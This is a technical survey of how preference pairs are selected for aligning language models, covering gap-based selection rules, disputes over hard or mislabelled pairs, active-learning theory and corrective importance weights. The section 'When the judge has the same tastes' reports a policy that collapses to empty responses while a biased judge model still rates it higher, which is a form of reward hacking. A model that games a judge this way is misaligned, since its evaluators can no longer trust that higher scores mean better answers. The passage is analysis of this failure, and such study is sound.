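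The pool of responses may also explain part of the contrast with Oh and colleagues' results. Thirty models of very different sizes produce responses of very different quality, so choosing the pair well can make a large difference. One policy's responses to the same prompt tend to be more alike.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) independently tested M_AP by training a Llama and a Qwen model, each with 8 billion parameters, on pairs from UltraFeedback. With a language model as the judge, M_AP beat random selection by 4 to 8 points on all four benchmarks for both models, which supports Huang and colleagues' results. But a simpler filter that used only a reward model, without the policy's margin, did better than M_AP on three of the four benchmarks for Llama and worse on all four for Qwen.

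None of these experiments compares the plain gap, M_+, with random selection. M_+ differs most from M_AP on pairs where the policy's ranking contradicts the label, and researchers disagree about whether such pairs are worth training on.

### The dispute over hard pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins. A preference-trained language model computes the margins, and a different model trains on the selected pairs. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, models trained on the selected pairs beat models trained on a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points across all four datasets tested. Reward models trained on the selected pairs also scored higher overall than those trained on random pairs.

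The argument for the rule is that DPO gives more weight to a pair with a margin near zero than to one with a large positive margin. Negative margins are left out of this argument as undesirable because they suggest that the label is reversed. But the rule ranks pairs by signed margin, so those with the most negative margins come first.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* recommends nearly the opposite. Its method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half, trains a model on each half, and uses each model to measure the DPO loss on the pairs it hasn't seen. It does this for three different splits, averages each pair's losses, and keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest averages. A high loss means a negative implicit margin, so the method discards many of the pairs that the small-margin rule would put first.

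The paper reports gains of 9–16 percentage points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2. A Mistral model rose from 12.5% to 28.9% and a Llama model from 15.5% to 25.3%. After adjustment for length, the gains shrink to 12.0 and 6.7 points. The paper notes that the method tends to favour longer responses. These gains are measured against DPO on the full dataset, not on a random half.

Both recommendations could be right for the amounts of data they involve. The easiest half of a dataset still contains a fair range of pairs, but a model may learn little from the easiest tenth, and in the Selective DPO experiments, keeping too small a share hurt results. The small-margin rule also stops working when it is too strict. On SHP, a large collection of human preferences, the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins produced a reward model that scored 70.6% on a standard benchmark, while the smallest 5% produced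 one that scored 62.8%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because that 5% is still about 19,000 pairs, and some 6,000 selected from UltraFeedback were enough for 73.3%.

This suggests that pairs with moderately small margins are useful and that those with the most negative margins are harmful. Deng and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since training on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative margins produced a far worse model than training on random pairs.

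Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. They estimated each training pair's influence, meaning how much an update on that pair would lower the loss on a separate validation set. They divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each. The least influential third made the model worse at ranking new pairs, the middle third improved it steadily, and the most influential third led to overfitting. Influence was positively correlated with the implicit margin (0.67 in one Llama model). A rule that ranks pairs by M_+ favours low implicit margins, so it would tend to select from the harmful, low-influence third.

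### Wrong labels or limited capacity?

Hard pairs could do harm because many of their labels are wrong, which would make the hardest pairs dangerous for any policy. They could also do harm because the policy isn't capable enough to learn from them, in which case a larger policy could use them.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* made the most serious attempt to separate the effects of limited capacity from those of wrong labels, and it argues mainly for limited capacity. In one test, the researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still dropped when training reached them. But reversing the labels could only have helped if most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. The test therefore rules out a majority of wrong labels, but not a large minority.

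A more selective correction reversed only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's rankings. This raised length-controlled win rates by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than removing the hard pairs did. These small gains are better evidence against mislabelling as the main cause, though this method can't correct labels that ArmoRM also gets wrong.

The strongest argument for limited capacity comes from Qwen models of three sizes. Training worked best on the easiest 64% of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Model size doesn't affect whether a label is wrong, so mislabelling alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. It could still contribute, because a larger model may be better at recognising wrong labels and so push more of them to the very end of the ranking, leaving a longer stretch of clean pairs before them.

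The researchers also looked at individual examples. Around the point where performance began to fall, the labels were right but the tasks were demanding, such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the hardest pairs, some labels looked plainly wrong. One prompt asked the model to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The preferred response punctuated the line but added a long description of the route, while the rejected one gave just the punctuated line. These are only a few examples from each level, but they fit a mixed explanation in which model capacity matters in the middle of the difficulty ranking and bad labels at the end.

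The loss function may be a third cause. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defined a pair's difficulty by how close language models' ratings of the two responses were. With DPO, 5,000 pairs with similar ratings trained a worse model than 5,000 with very different ratings. But the similarly rated pairs became useful when the model learned only to imitate the preferred response. Pang and colleagues attribute the harm to DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses when they are nearly alike.

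Their result doesn't rule out wrong labels. If two responses are about equally good and the label is wrong, imitating the labelled winner is harmless, but DPO would also push the policy away from the slightly better response. Their definition of difficulty also matters, because ratings and losses identify different pairs as difficult. In the Selective DPO data, the differences between ratings overlapped heavily across easy, medium and difficult pairs.

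Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that wrong labels play a part. Training on the third of pairs with the least influence led the model to rank new pairs the wrong way round on average. Wrong labels explain this more easily than difficulty does, since a pair that is merely too hard should teach a model little. However, the training and validation labels came from the same dataset, so if that dataset has a systematic bias, a correct label that goes against the bias will also look like noise.

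The small-margin paper's reward models were worse at judging reasoning than those trained on random pairs in three of the four datasets, by as much as 5.7 points. Either explanation could account for this, and the paper didn't test for mislabelling.

Preference datasets contain enough doubtful labels for the question to matter. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one. Some of those disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes. Having people relabel a random sample of the hardest pairs would show how many are labeling errors instead.

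### When the judge has the same tastes

A model judge can score an entrenched error as progress. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the safety model Beaver both labelled the pairs and judged the result. The Gemma policy's responses averaged 206 characters at the start. By step 300, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and by step 500 all of them were. Beaver still rated the trained policy higher in more than 70% of comparisons, probably because an empty response contains nothing harmful.

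With DeBERTa, the weak judge, failures were less obvious. The most consistent example across runs is a Qwen policy trained on random harmlessness pairs, which averaged a 98% win rate while its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3%. But win rates under DeBERTa weren't always high. The spread of results for the Llama policy in the same setting implies that one of its three runs won less than 30% of its comparisons.

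Selection makes the problem worse when it changes how often the policy makes the shared error. Suppose, in an invented example, that the policy gives confident wrong answers on 30% of prompts after training on gap-selected pairs and on 10% after training on random pairs. The judge has the same bias as the reward model and prefers those answers to the starting model's 90% of the time, while people prefer them 10% of the time. On all other prompts, both trained models are as good as the starting model.

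| Training pairs | Win rate from the judge | Win rate from people |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 46% |
| Chosen by gap | 62% | 38% |

Gap selection scores 8 points above random selection when rated by the judge, but 8 points below it when rated by people. Both policies are also worse than the starting model, though the judge's figures don't show this. The published advantages of M_AP over random selection are about this size, so a shared bias could in principle account for them. There is no evidence that it does, and M_AP's design should reduce the risk compared with the plain gap.

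Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model has different biases. Benchmarks with checkable answers are safer, and they make Melikidze and colleagues' results more convincing than a win rate alone would. But such benchmarks mostly miss errors of tone or emphasis, such as sounding too certain.

### An experiment with planted errors

Researchers could settle much of this by planting known errors in the labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) offers a partial precedent. It trained models on labels recording which of two preference pairs showed the stronger preference, and flipped some of those labels. Win rates fell as the share of flipped labels rose. In one variant, flips were more likely when the two preferences were similar in strength. Neither kind of flip depends on what the responses contain, whereas a reward model's bias would.

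Researchers could plant a bias using factual questions that each have a correct, hedged answer and a wrong, confident one. They would train one reward model on correct labels and another on labels that mostly favour the confident answer. A third would train on labels with the same number reversed, but at random, to test whether it matters that the errors follow a pattern. Each reward model would then score and label a large pool that mixes these questions with ordinary prompts.

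The next step is to select equal numbers of pairs by M_+, by M_AP, by explicit margin and at random. Counting the planted errors in each selection would show whether a rule concentrates them, before any training run. The researchers should count once with a policy at the start of preference training and again after a round or two, because in the simplified model gap selection filters out errors at first and collects them later.

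They would then train a policy on each selection for several rounds, with many more than three runs per rule, because one collapsed run can dominate the average of a few. Training another policy on the same pairs with the planted errors corrected would help with the dispute over hard pairs by separating harm caused by the labels, which would disappear, from harm with another cause, such as difficulty, which would remain.

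Finally, people would compare responses to new prompts from the gap-trained policy and the policy trained on random pairs, without knowing which policy wrote which. With the invented figures above, they would prefer the gap-trained policy about 42% of the time, and roughly 300 comparisons would usually distinguish that from an even split. A model judge with the planted bias should score the same responses. If it scores the gap-trained policy higher but people don't prefer that policy, gap selection has entrenched the error.

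## What did active learning find out about training on selected examples?

Active learning researchers studied training on selected examples long before developers began selecting preference pairs. Many of their warnings also apply to gap-based selection, but most of their theory assumes that the labels come from an independent source. That assumption fails when the same reward model both selects and labels the pairs.

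### The overlooked group

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* uses a toy problem to show why selecting examples is attractive. Points on a line are labeled negative to the left of an unknown threshold and positive to the right. If a learner needs labels for a million randomly chosen points to locate the threshold, a learner that always asks about the middle of the range where the threshold could still be needs about 20.

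Many practical methods are based on this idea and query the point closest to the learner's current boundary. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with four groups of points in which this approach goes permanently wrong.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative |
| 2 | 5% | positive |
| 3 | 5% | negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
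| 4 | 45% | positive |

The learner can only pick a threshold and call everything to the right of it positive. The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It misclassifies only the left half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels. If it starts with ten, there is a 35% chance that they all come from the two large groups. When they do, the first boundary falls inside group 3, and so does every later query. The learner settles on a threshold in the middle of group 3 and mislabels all of group 2, for an error of 5%. Even an unlimited number of labels wouldn't help, because none of them would come from group 2. Random labelling would eventually lead to the better threshold.

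Dasgupta describes methods that avoid this problem by keeping every threshold that is still plausible and requesting labels for points that those thresholds classify differently. Thresholds on both sides of group 2 remain plausible at first, so the learner requests labels from that group.

M_AP similarly fails to select pairs that the policy ranks confidently but wrongly. Neither M_AP nor the plain gap, M_+, prioritizes mistakes that the policy and the reward model share.

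Those shared mistakes are harder to fix than the learner's mistake in the line example, which a few random queries in group 2 would expose. If the reward model supplies the labels, the labels on a random sample of pairs will repeat its mistake.

### Correct labels, wrong line

The learner gets trapped because its model is misspecified, meaning that no single threshold classifies all four groups correctly. If one did, querying near the boundary would find it. When a model is misspecified, selecting examples can cause a lasting error even if every label is right.

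Suppose the true function is y = x² and the model is a straight line. Fitting the line by least squares to correct labels at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.083. If a selection rule keeps only the last two points, the slope is 1.5 and the intercept is −0.5.

| x | True value | Line from all three points | Line from the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.50 |
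| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The second line fits its training points perfectly but is badly wrong at 0. A developer who checked it only on selected data would find no error. More labels from the same region don't help. Even unlimited correct labels spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 give a line with a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −0.54, which is slightly worse at 0. But a quadratic model trained on labels at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 matches the true function everywhere.

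*Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression* (Sugiyama, 2006) shows why extra labels don't remove the error caused by training on selected examples. A fitted model's error includes variance, which comes from noise in the labels and shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of labels n grows. It also includes bias, which here comes from training on a different distribution of inputs from the one the model is tested on. With ordinary least squares, this bias is of order δ², where δ measures how far the true function lies outside the model class, and it doesn't shrink as n grows. If the model class contains the true function, δ and the bias are both zero.

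In *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, Bach proves a similar result for a family of models that includes logistic regression. The bias disappears if the model is well specified, or if corrective weights undo the effect of selection. In Bach's simulations on synthetic data, three common selection rules, including one that always queried the most uncertain point, did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong estimate.

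This result applies fairly directly to some reward models. If a developer freezes a language model and trains only a linear layer on top with the Bradley-Terry loss, the reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. For example, a model might be able to learn only one overall preference for or against confident answers. If the selected pairs all come from topics on which the confident answer is right, the model will overrate confidence on other topics, even though every label is correct.

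There is some evidence that selection bias harms neural networks less than linear regression, which is much less flexible. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, found that removing the bias improved linear regression, where every point affects the whole line. For neural networks trained on relatively little data, removing it had little effect or made the results worse. Their explanation is that each example mostly affects a network's predictions for similar inputs, and that the bias can help by limiting overfitting.

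### DPO with a limited policy

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities over responses. A real language model has billions of parameters, but the number of possible responses is vastly larger. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, therefore treat misspecification as the normal case. They show that DPO minimises

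sum over pairs of n · KL( p ‖ q )

where n is the number of times the data compares a pair of responses, p is the true probability that people prefer the first, and q is the probability that the policy's implicit margin implies. If the policy can match every p, the counts don't affect the answer. Otherwise, the counts determine which preferences the policy fits and which it gets wrong.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose true rewards are equivalent to 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities in proportion to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so making either the best or the middle response more likely makes the other less likely. The data is unlimited and follows people's true Bradley-Terry preferences. The table shows the results for β = 1, with probabilities in percent.

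| Pairs that dominate the data | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33 | 33 | 33 | 1.00 |
| Middle against worst | 9 | 67 | 24 | 0.85 |
| Best against middle | 51 | 19 | 31 | 1.20 |
| Best against worst | 87 | 2 | 12 | 1.75 |
| All three equally | 48 | 21 | 31 | 1.17 |

If most comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three, and the average reward falls below its starting value. If the other comparisons are split evenly, the policy starts to move in the wrong direction once middle-worst pairs exceed about 65% of the data. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change the result.

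The example doesn't show that gap-based selection is harmful, though. Suppose the reward model is perfect. Before training, the largest gap is on the best and worst responses, which is the most useful pair to train on. As the policy learns from that pair, it begins to rank the middle response below the worst one, so the gap on those two grows. If training takes small steps and always uses the pair with the largest gap, the policy settles at a probability of about 51% for the best response, slightly higher than with equal sampling.

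At that point, two of the three pairs still have gaps of 1.5, which never close even though the reward model has made no mistakes. In practice, a gap that persists through training could therefore come from the policy's limits or from an error in the reward model.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable value for each response so that the loss can account for preferences the policy can't represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured how well it ranked the responses in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. AuxDPO raised accuracy by 32% over the base model, while DPO raised it by 14%.

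This suggests that misspecification affects real language models, although the extra values could also help for some other reason. DPO's dependence on the sampled pairs is well established in theory, but the experiment didn't vary which pairs the models trained on, so the size of the effect in language models is still unknown.

### How the pairs are made

Developers already select data when they choose which responses to pair, before any rule ranks a pool of pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what a reward model learns when pairs are built in a common way, by sampling N responses, marking the best as preferred and pairing it with another.

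Their simplest case draws the rejected response independently from the same base model. Let F be the share of the base model's responses that a given response beats. If each individual response is rare, the learned reward works out at approximately

(N − 1) · log F + a constant for the prompt

The learned reward thus depends on a response's rank among the base model's outputs, not on the size of its true advantage. If one response beats 90% of the others and another beats 60%, the margin between them is about 0.4 for N = 2, 1.6 for N = 5 and 6.1 for N = 16, even though people's preference between them is the same in each case. When a developer uses such a reward model to compute explicit margins, part of the policy-reward gap comes from N.

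Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in this case, the learned reward still ranks responses in the same order as the original judge. That is reassuring if the judge is reliable. But if another reward model picked the best response, the new one learns that model's ranking, including its mistakes.

When training pairs the best response with the worst, as Meng and colleagues did, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as in DPO with such labels. The final margins therefore depend on the limits of the model class. Pukdee and colleagues show that the resulting rewards approach those of a similar independent case as N increases.

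A larger N makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts and responses from a Llama model, N = 2 never overtook larger values, but it reached the same accuracy with 8,192 pairs as N = 16 did with 2,048, and used half as many generated responses.

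On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses to the pool before pairing improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues explain that mediocre responses help to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. A developer who keeps only strong responses could therefore make a reward model less accurate on the comparisons that matter most for safety, even if every label is correct.

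### Examples that are noisy or impossible to learn

A model can be uncertain about an example because it still has something to learn from it, or because the example is ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Selecting examples by uncertainty doesn't distinguish between these cases.

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They used five models and four datasets. The methods showed little or no improvement over random selection and sometimes did worse.

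Karamcheti and colleagues traced the problem to what they call collective outliers, which are groups of examples that active learning methods tend to select but models fail to learn. Some are questions that require reading text in the image or knowing what a symbol stands for. Others, such as "What is on the shelf?", can have several right answers. Active learning became more efficient when the researchers removed these outliers from the pool, which is good evidence that the outliers caused the problem.

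A preference pair that the policy can't learn would cause the same problem under a gap rule. Its implicit margin stays low no matter how often the policy trains on it, so the pair returns to the top of the ranking every round. It would also rank highly under M_AP if its implicit margin stayed near zero.

Wrong labels are a separate danger. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) notes that the most uncertain examples typically also have noisier labels. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, measured the effect of this noise by adding artificial errors to three datasets, on breast cancer, banknotes and telescope signals. A logistic regression started with 20 clean labels and collected 100 more, choosing examples either at random or by uncertainty.

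With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points on average over the whole run. It still did better on average on all three datasets when 30% of the labels in the pool were wrong. Concentrating the errors on difficult examples reduced the advantage on the breast cancer data by about another point for most of the error rates tested, but did not reliably reduce it on the other two datasets.

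Uy also compared runs with about the same share of wrong labels to see whether errors on hard examples do more damage than scattered ones. Uy found no reliable sign that they do, and on the telescope data the scattered errors were sometimes worse. How much selection helped also depended on the measure used. On clean telescope data, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but detected 9.2 points fewer of the real signals when the false alarm rate was held at 10%.

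These results show that noisy labels don't always ruin active learning. But Uy kept the chance of a wrong label below 45% for every example, so even the hardest examples were more likely to be labeled right than wrong. The experiment doesn't cover the errors of a biased reward model, which can be wrong almost every time on a particular kind of pair, such as a confident wrong answer against a hedged right one.

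Active learning has also shown encouraging results on preference data labelled by people. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, report that human labellers typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, and that an earlier attempt at active learning on such data had shown no benefit over random selection. They found that selecting by uncertainty alone produced redundant examples. Also favouring varied prompts reduced the number of labels needed by 33% on one dataset and 68% on another, compared with random selection. So selection can work well with quite noisy labels, at least if the noise comes from people.

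### When the label's error drives the selection

Human noise is easier to tolerate partly because it plays no role in choosing the examples, and the theory depends on this. Sugiyama assumes that each label is the true value plus independent noise with mean zero. Bach assumes that the label of a chosen example comes from the true distribution for that example. Farquhar and colleagues state that the choice of the next example must not depend on the labels of examples still in the pool. Recent theory on preferences keeps similar assumptions. For instance, Zhao and Jun (2026) assume in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that human annotators supply the labels and that the model class contains the truth.

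By contrast, a gap rule with reward model labels needs the reward model's scores for the whole pool before it selects any pairs, so a single scoring error can both get a pair selected and reverse its label.

In a variation on the y = x² example, suppose the model is quadratic, so it can represent the truth, and already predicts x² exactly. Each x in the pool has two labels, one 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. If a rule chooses values of x and keeps both labels for each, the errors cancel and the model stays correct, however unevenly the rule chooses.

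If the rule keeps the half of the pool where the label exceeds the prediction by the most, it keeps every label that is too high and discards the rest. The model was perfect before training, but it now learns x² + 0.1. A better model class solved the problem in the straight-line example, but it does not help here.

Inflated scores are somewhat less harmful in preference training, because they cause this kind of damage in DPO only if they rank the worse response above the better one.

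If the reward model's ranking counts as the truth, selecting pairs by the gap between its scores breaks no assumption of the classical results. A reward model normally gives the same pair the same scores every time, so the gap is a property of the pair. The classical results then apply, but, like Huang and colleagues' convergence theorem, they describe how well the policy learns the reward model's preferences, not people's.

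If people label the selected pairs, the reward model's errors still influence which pairs they see but no longer determine the labels.

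## Can corrective weights undo the selection?

Corrective weights can make a selected sample represent its pool again, as long as every pair in the pool had some chance of selection. They can't correct the labels, so if the reward model mislabeled 15% of the pool, a perfectly weighted sample is still 15% wrong. The weights are more useful when people check the labels, because a sample chosen by reward gap can then give an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the whole pool.

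### Counting by the chance of selection

Suppose a pool has four preference pairs, one of them mislabelled. A selection rule draws the mislabelled pair half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Over many draws, 50% of its picks are wrong, although only 25% of the pool is. The correction is to weight each pick by the pair's chance under random selection (1/4) divided by its actual chance. The mislabelled pair gets a weight of 0.5 and the others get 1.5. Half the draws now add 0.5 to the error count and the rest add nothing, so the weighted error rate averages 25%.

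Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) builds a learning method on it. The learner takes examples one at a time, computes a probability p for each, and requests the label with probability p. Each labelled example then counts 1/p times in the training loss. If p is 0.25, the learner requests the label one time in four and counts the example four times, so on average the example contributes as much as if its label were always requested. As long as p never falls below a fixed positive minimum, the learner approaches the best model in its class, even under misspecification. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example of four groups on a line, such a learner would eventually request labels from the overlooked group and find the better threshold.

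To set p, the learner keeps every candidate model that still fits the labels reasonably well. It then finds the largest difference in loss that any two candidates could have on the new example. Examples on which the candidates agree rarely need a label.

Under suitable conditions, the learner requests roughly L·T labels over T examples, plus a term that grows more slowly than T, where L is the loss of the best model in the class. If even the best model is often wrong, the learner keeps requesting a sizeable share of the labels, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that no active learner can avoid this. A small minimum probability p can also increase the number of labels needed. In the worst case, the method needs 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, which is 8 times as many for p = 0.5 and 800 times as many for p = 0.05.

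### The LURE weights

Preference pipelines usually choose pairs from a fixed pool, and each pick changes the remaining pairs' chances of being chosen. Farquhar and colleagues derived corrective weights for this case.

Active learning picks M items from a pool of N, and the m-th pick has loss L_m. The usual estimate of the average loss is the unweighted average over the picks. This estimate is biased because each item influences it in proportion to its chance of selection, and active learning tends to choose surprising items, which have high losses.

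Their first estimator makes a new estimate of the average loss over the pool at each pick. At step m, the losses on the earlier picks are already known, so each gets a weight of 1/N, where N is the pool size. The new pick, weighted by the inverse of its probability, represents everything not yet picked. The estimate from each step is right on average, and so is the mean of all M estimates. But early picks count again at every later step. With 260 random picks from a pool of 1,000, the first would have a weight of 1.26 and the last 0.74, although there is no good reason to weight them differently.

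The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, combines the steps in a way that removes this imbalance:

LURE = (1/M) · sum of v_m · L_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1 ]

Here q_m is the rule's probability of choosing that item at step m. At that point N − m + 1 items remain, so the fraction inside the brackets is the item's chance under random selection divided by its actual chance. If the two chances are equal, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the rule was three times as likely as random selection to choose the item, the fraction is 1/3 and the bracket is −2/3.

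The factor in front of the bracket sets how much of that correction applies. With 260 picks from 1,000, the factor rises from 0.74 for the first pick to 1 for the last. An item with three times its random chance of being picked therefore gets a weight of 0.51 if it comes first and 0.33 if it comes last. The average weight is 1 at every position. As M approaches N, the weights even out, because a sample that contains the whole pool needs no correction.

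### A chance for every pair

LURE is unbiased only if q is above zero for every item still in the pool. A rule that keeps only the top 40% of pairs, like the one Huang and colleagues used, breaks this condition because it gives the excluded pairs no chance of selection. Reweighting the selected pairs cannot account for the excluded ones, so the estimate is too low by the amount the excluded pairs contribute to the pool's average loss.

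Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to restore the condition. One is to sample with a softmax, drawing each pair with probability proportional to exp(gap / τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 5, the mislabelled Zulu pair, with its gap of 11.7, would be about 7 times as likely to be drawn as a pair with a gap of 1.7, roughly the average for its dataset. At a temperature of 1, it would be about 22,000 times as likely. The condition would still hold, but average pairs would hardly ever be drawn, and any that were would have very large weights.

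The other way is to make a fixed share of the picks at random. If that share is 10%, every remaining pair has at least a tenth of the chance it would have under fully random selection, so no LURE weight can exceed 10. But if the other 90% of picks always take the top-ranked pair, those picks are nearly certain and get little weight. Out of 260 picks, about 26 random ones would then get most of the weight in the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead draws items in proportion to a score and mixes in a small random share, which spreads the weight more evenly.

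### A thousand pairs

Suppose the reward model has mislabelled 150 pairs in a pool of 1,000, and a selection rule picks 60% of the mislabelled pairs and 20% of the others. It selects 90 mislabelled pairs and 170 correctly labelled ones, so about 35% of the selected labels are wrong.

A rule can't set these rates directly, because it has only the gaps to go on. The table shows an invented pool in which the gaps produce them. Each weight is the average chance of selection, 26%, divided by the pair's own chance. (LURE's weights would differ slightly, because they also depend on the order of the picks.)

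| Pairs | Wrong in pool | Right in pool | Chance of selection | Wrong, selected | Right, selected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 110 | 170 | 80% | 88 | 136 | 0.325 |
| Small gap | 40 | 680 | 5% | 2 | 34 | 5.2 |
| All | 150 | 850 | 26% | 90 | 170 | |

The selected pairs with wrong labels have an average weight of 0.43, and those with right labels average 1.3. After weighting, the 90 wrong pairs count as 39 and the 170 right ones as 221, which brings the share of wrong labels back to 15%.

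Corrective weights remove the extra concentration of errors that selection caused, but they leave the reward model's own errors in place. They can't lower the error rate any further because they depend on the reward gap between the two responses, not on whether the label is right.

Weighting also cancels much of the reason for selecting. The weighted loss is meant to give the same result as training on the whole pool, so a developer who chose large-gap pairs because they seemed to teach more loses that emphasis. The sample also becomes less informative, because the 36 small-gap pairs carry 72% of the total weight. By a standard approximation, the 260 weighted pairs are only about as informative as 68 equally weighted ones. When the reward model supplies the labels at almost no cost, 260 random pairs would better approximate training on the whole pool.

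van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, make a related point. Weights correct the average picture, but regions that the rule rarely sampled still contain few examples, so a model that needs detail there may learn more from a random sample. This matters if a developer selects pairs for one policy and later trains another on them. In one of their experiments, single outliers with heavy weights often threw a classifier off, and it did consistently worse than one trained on random examples. They had to tune the data carefully to produce this effect, so it may be uncommon.

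### Weights in neural network training

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the weights helped when fitting a straight line to curved data, but not when training neural networks. The networks were Bayesian, meaning they learn a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of just one. The main network had about 80,000 parameters and classified MNIST handwritten digits, with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. LURE's weights removed the bias from the loss estimate, but networks trained with them did slightly worse on test data. Three variations, including one with pictures of clothing, gave similar results.

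This happened because two biases partly cancelled. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, since a model fits the examples it trained on better than new ones. Selecting hard examples makes it too high. On the digits the two biases were of similar size, so removing only the selection bias left the overfitting bias with nothing to offset it. The straight-line model barely overfitted, so removing the selection bias clearly helped.

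In large networks, weights can also lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but their effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. The same happened with BERT, a pretrained language model, on a paraphrase task, and with images after the researchers flipped 5% of the labels.

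Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain intuitively why weights can lose their effect. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. If a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, long training with a logistic loss leads to the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples, and repeating an example doesn't move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, develop the theory for deep networks. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how fast the logistic loss shrinks as an example's margin grows. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual weighted loss.

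DPO's loss is logistic too, so the weights should eventually stop affecting a policy that can fit every label. Most preference training stops long before that, though. Huang and colleagues trained for one epoch in their main comparison, whereas BERT took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on two common digits and two rare ones. Without weights, it learned to tell the rare digits apart only around step 183, but with weights it had learned to tell all four digits apart by about step 70. Weights would therefore probably affect a normal DPO run, by an amount that depends on when training stops. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) also cites earlier work in which weights affected larger models less than smaller ones.

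Leaving examples out has a more lasting effect than giving them less weight. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class clearly changed the network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. In the pool of 1,000, a developer could keep all the selected small-gap pairs and a random one in 16 of the selected large-gap pairs. The remaining 36 small-gap and 14 large-gap pairs would have the pool's 15% error rate and need no weights, but the developer would have discarded four fifths of the selection.

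### Auditing the labels

Weights work better for measuring errors than for training, because estimating an error rate involves no overfitting and no long training run in which the weights could lose their effect. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that LURE usually helps with evaluation and has little downside.

Suppose people relabel the 260 selected pairs and find 90 mistakes. The raw error rate, 35%, describes the data that the policy would train on. The weighted estimate, 15%, describes the reward model's labels across the whole pool. Comparing the two shows whether the rule concentrates mistakes, and it takes only one sample. If the rule never picked small-gap pairs, the weighted estimate would average 11%, because it would miss 40 of the pool's 150 errors.

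The estimate is unbiased however poor the reward model is, because the rule doesn't have people's answers when it selects.

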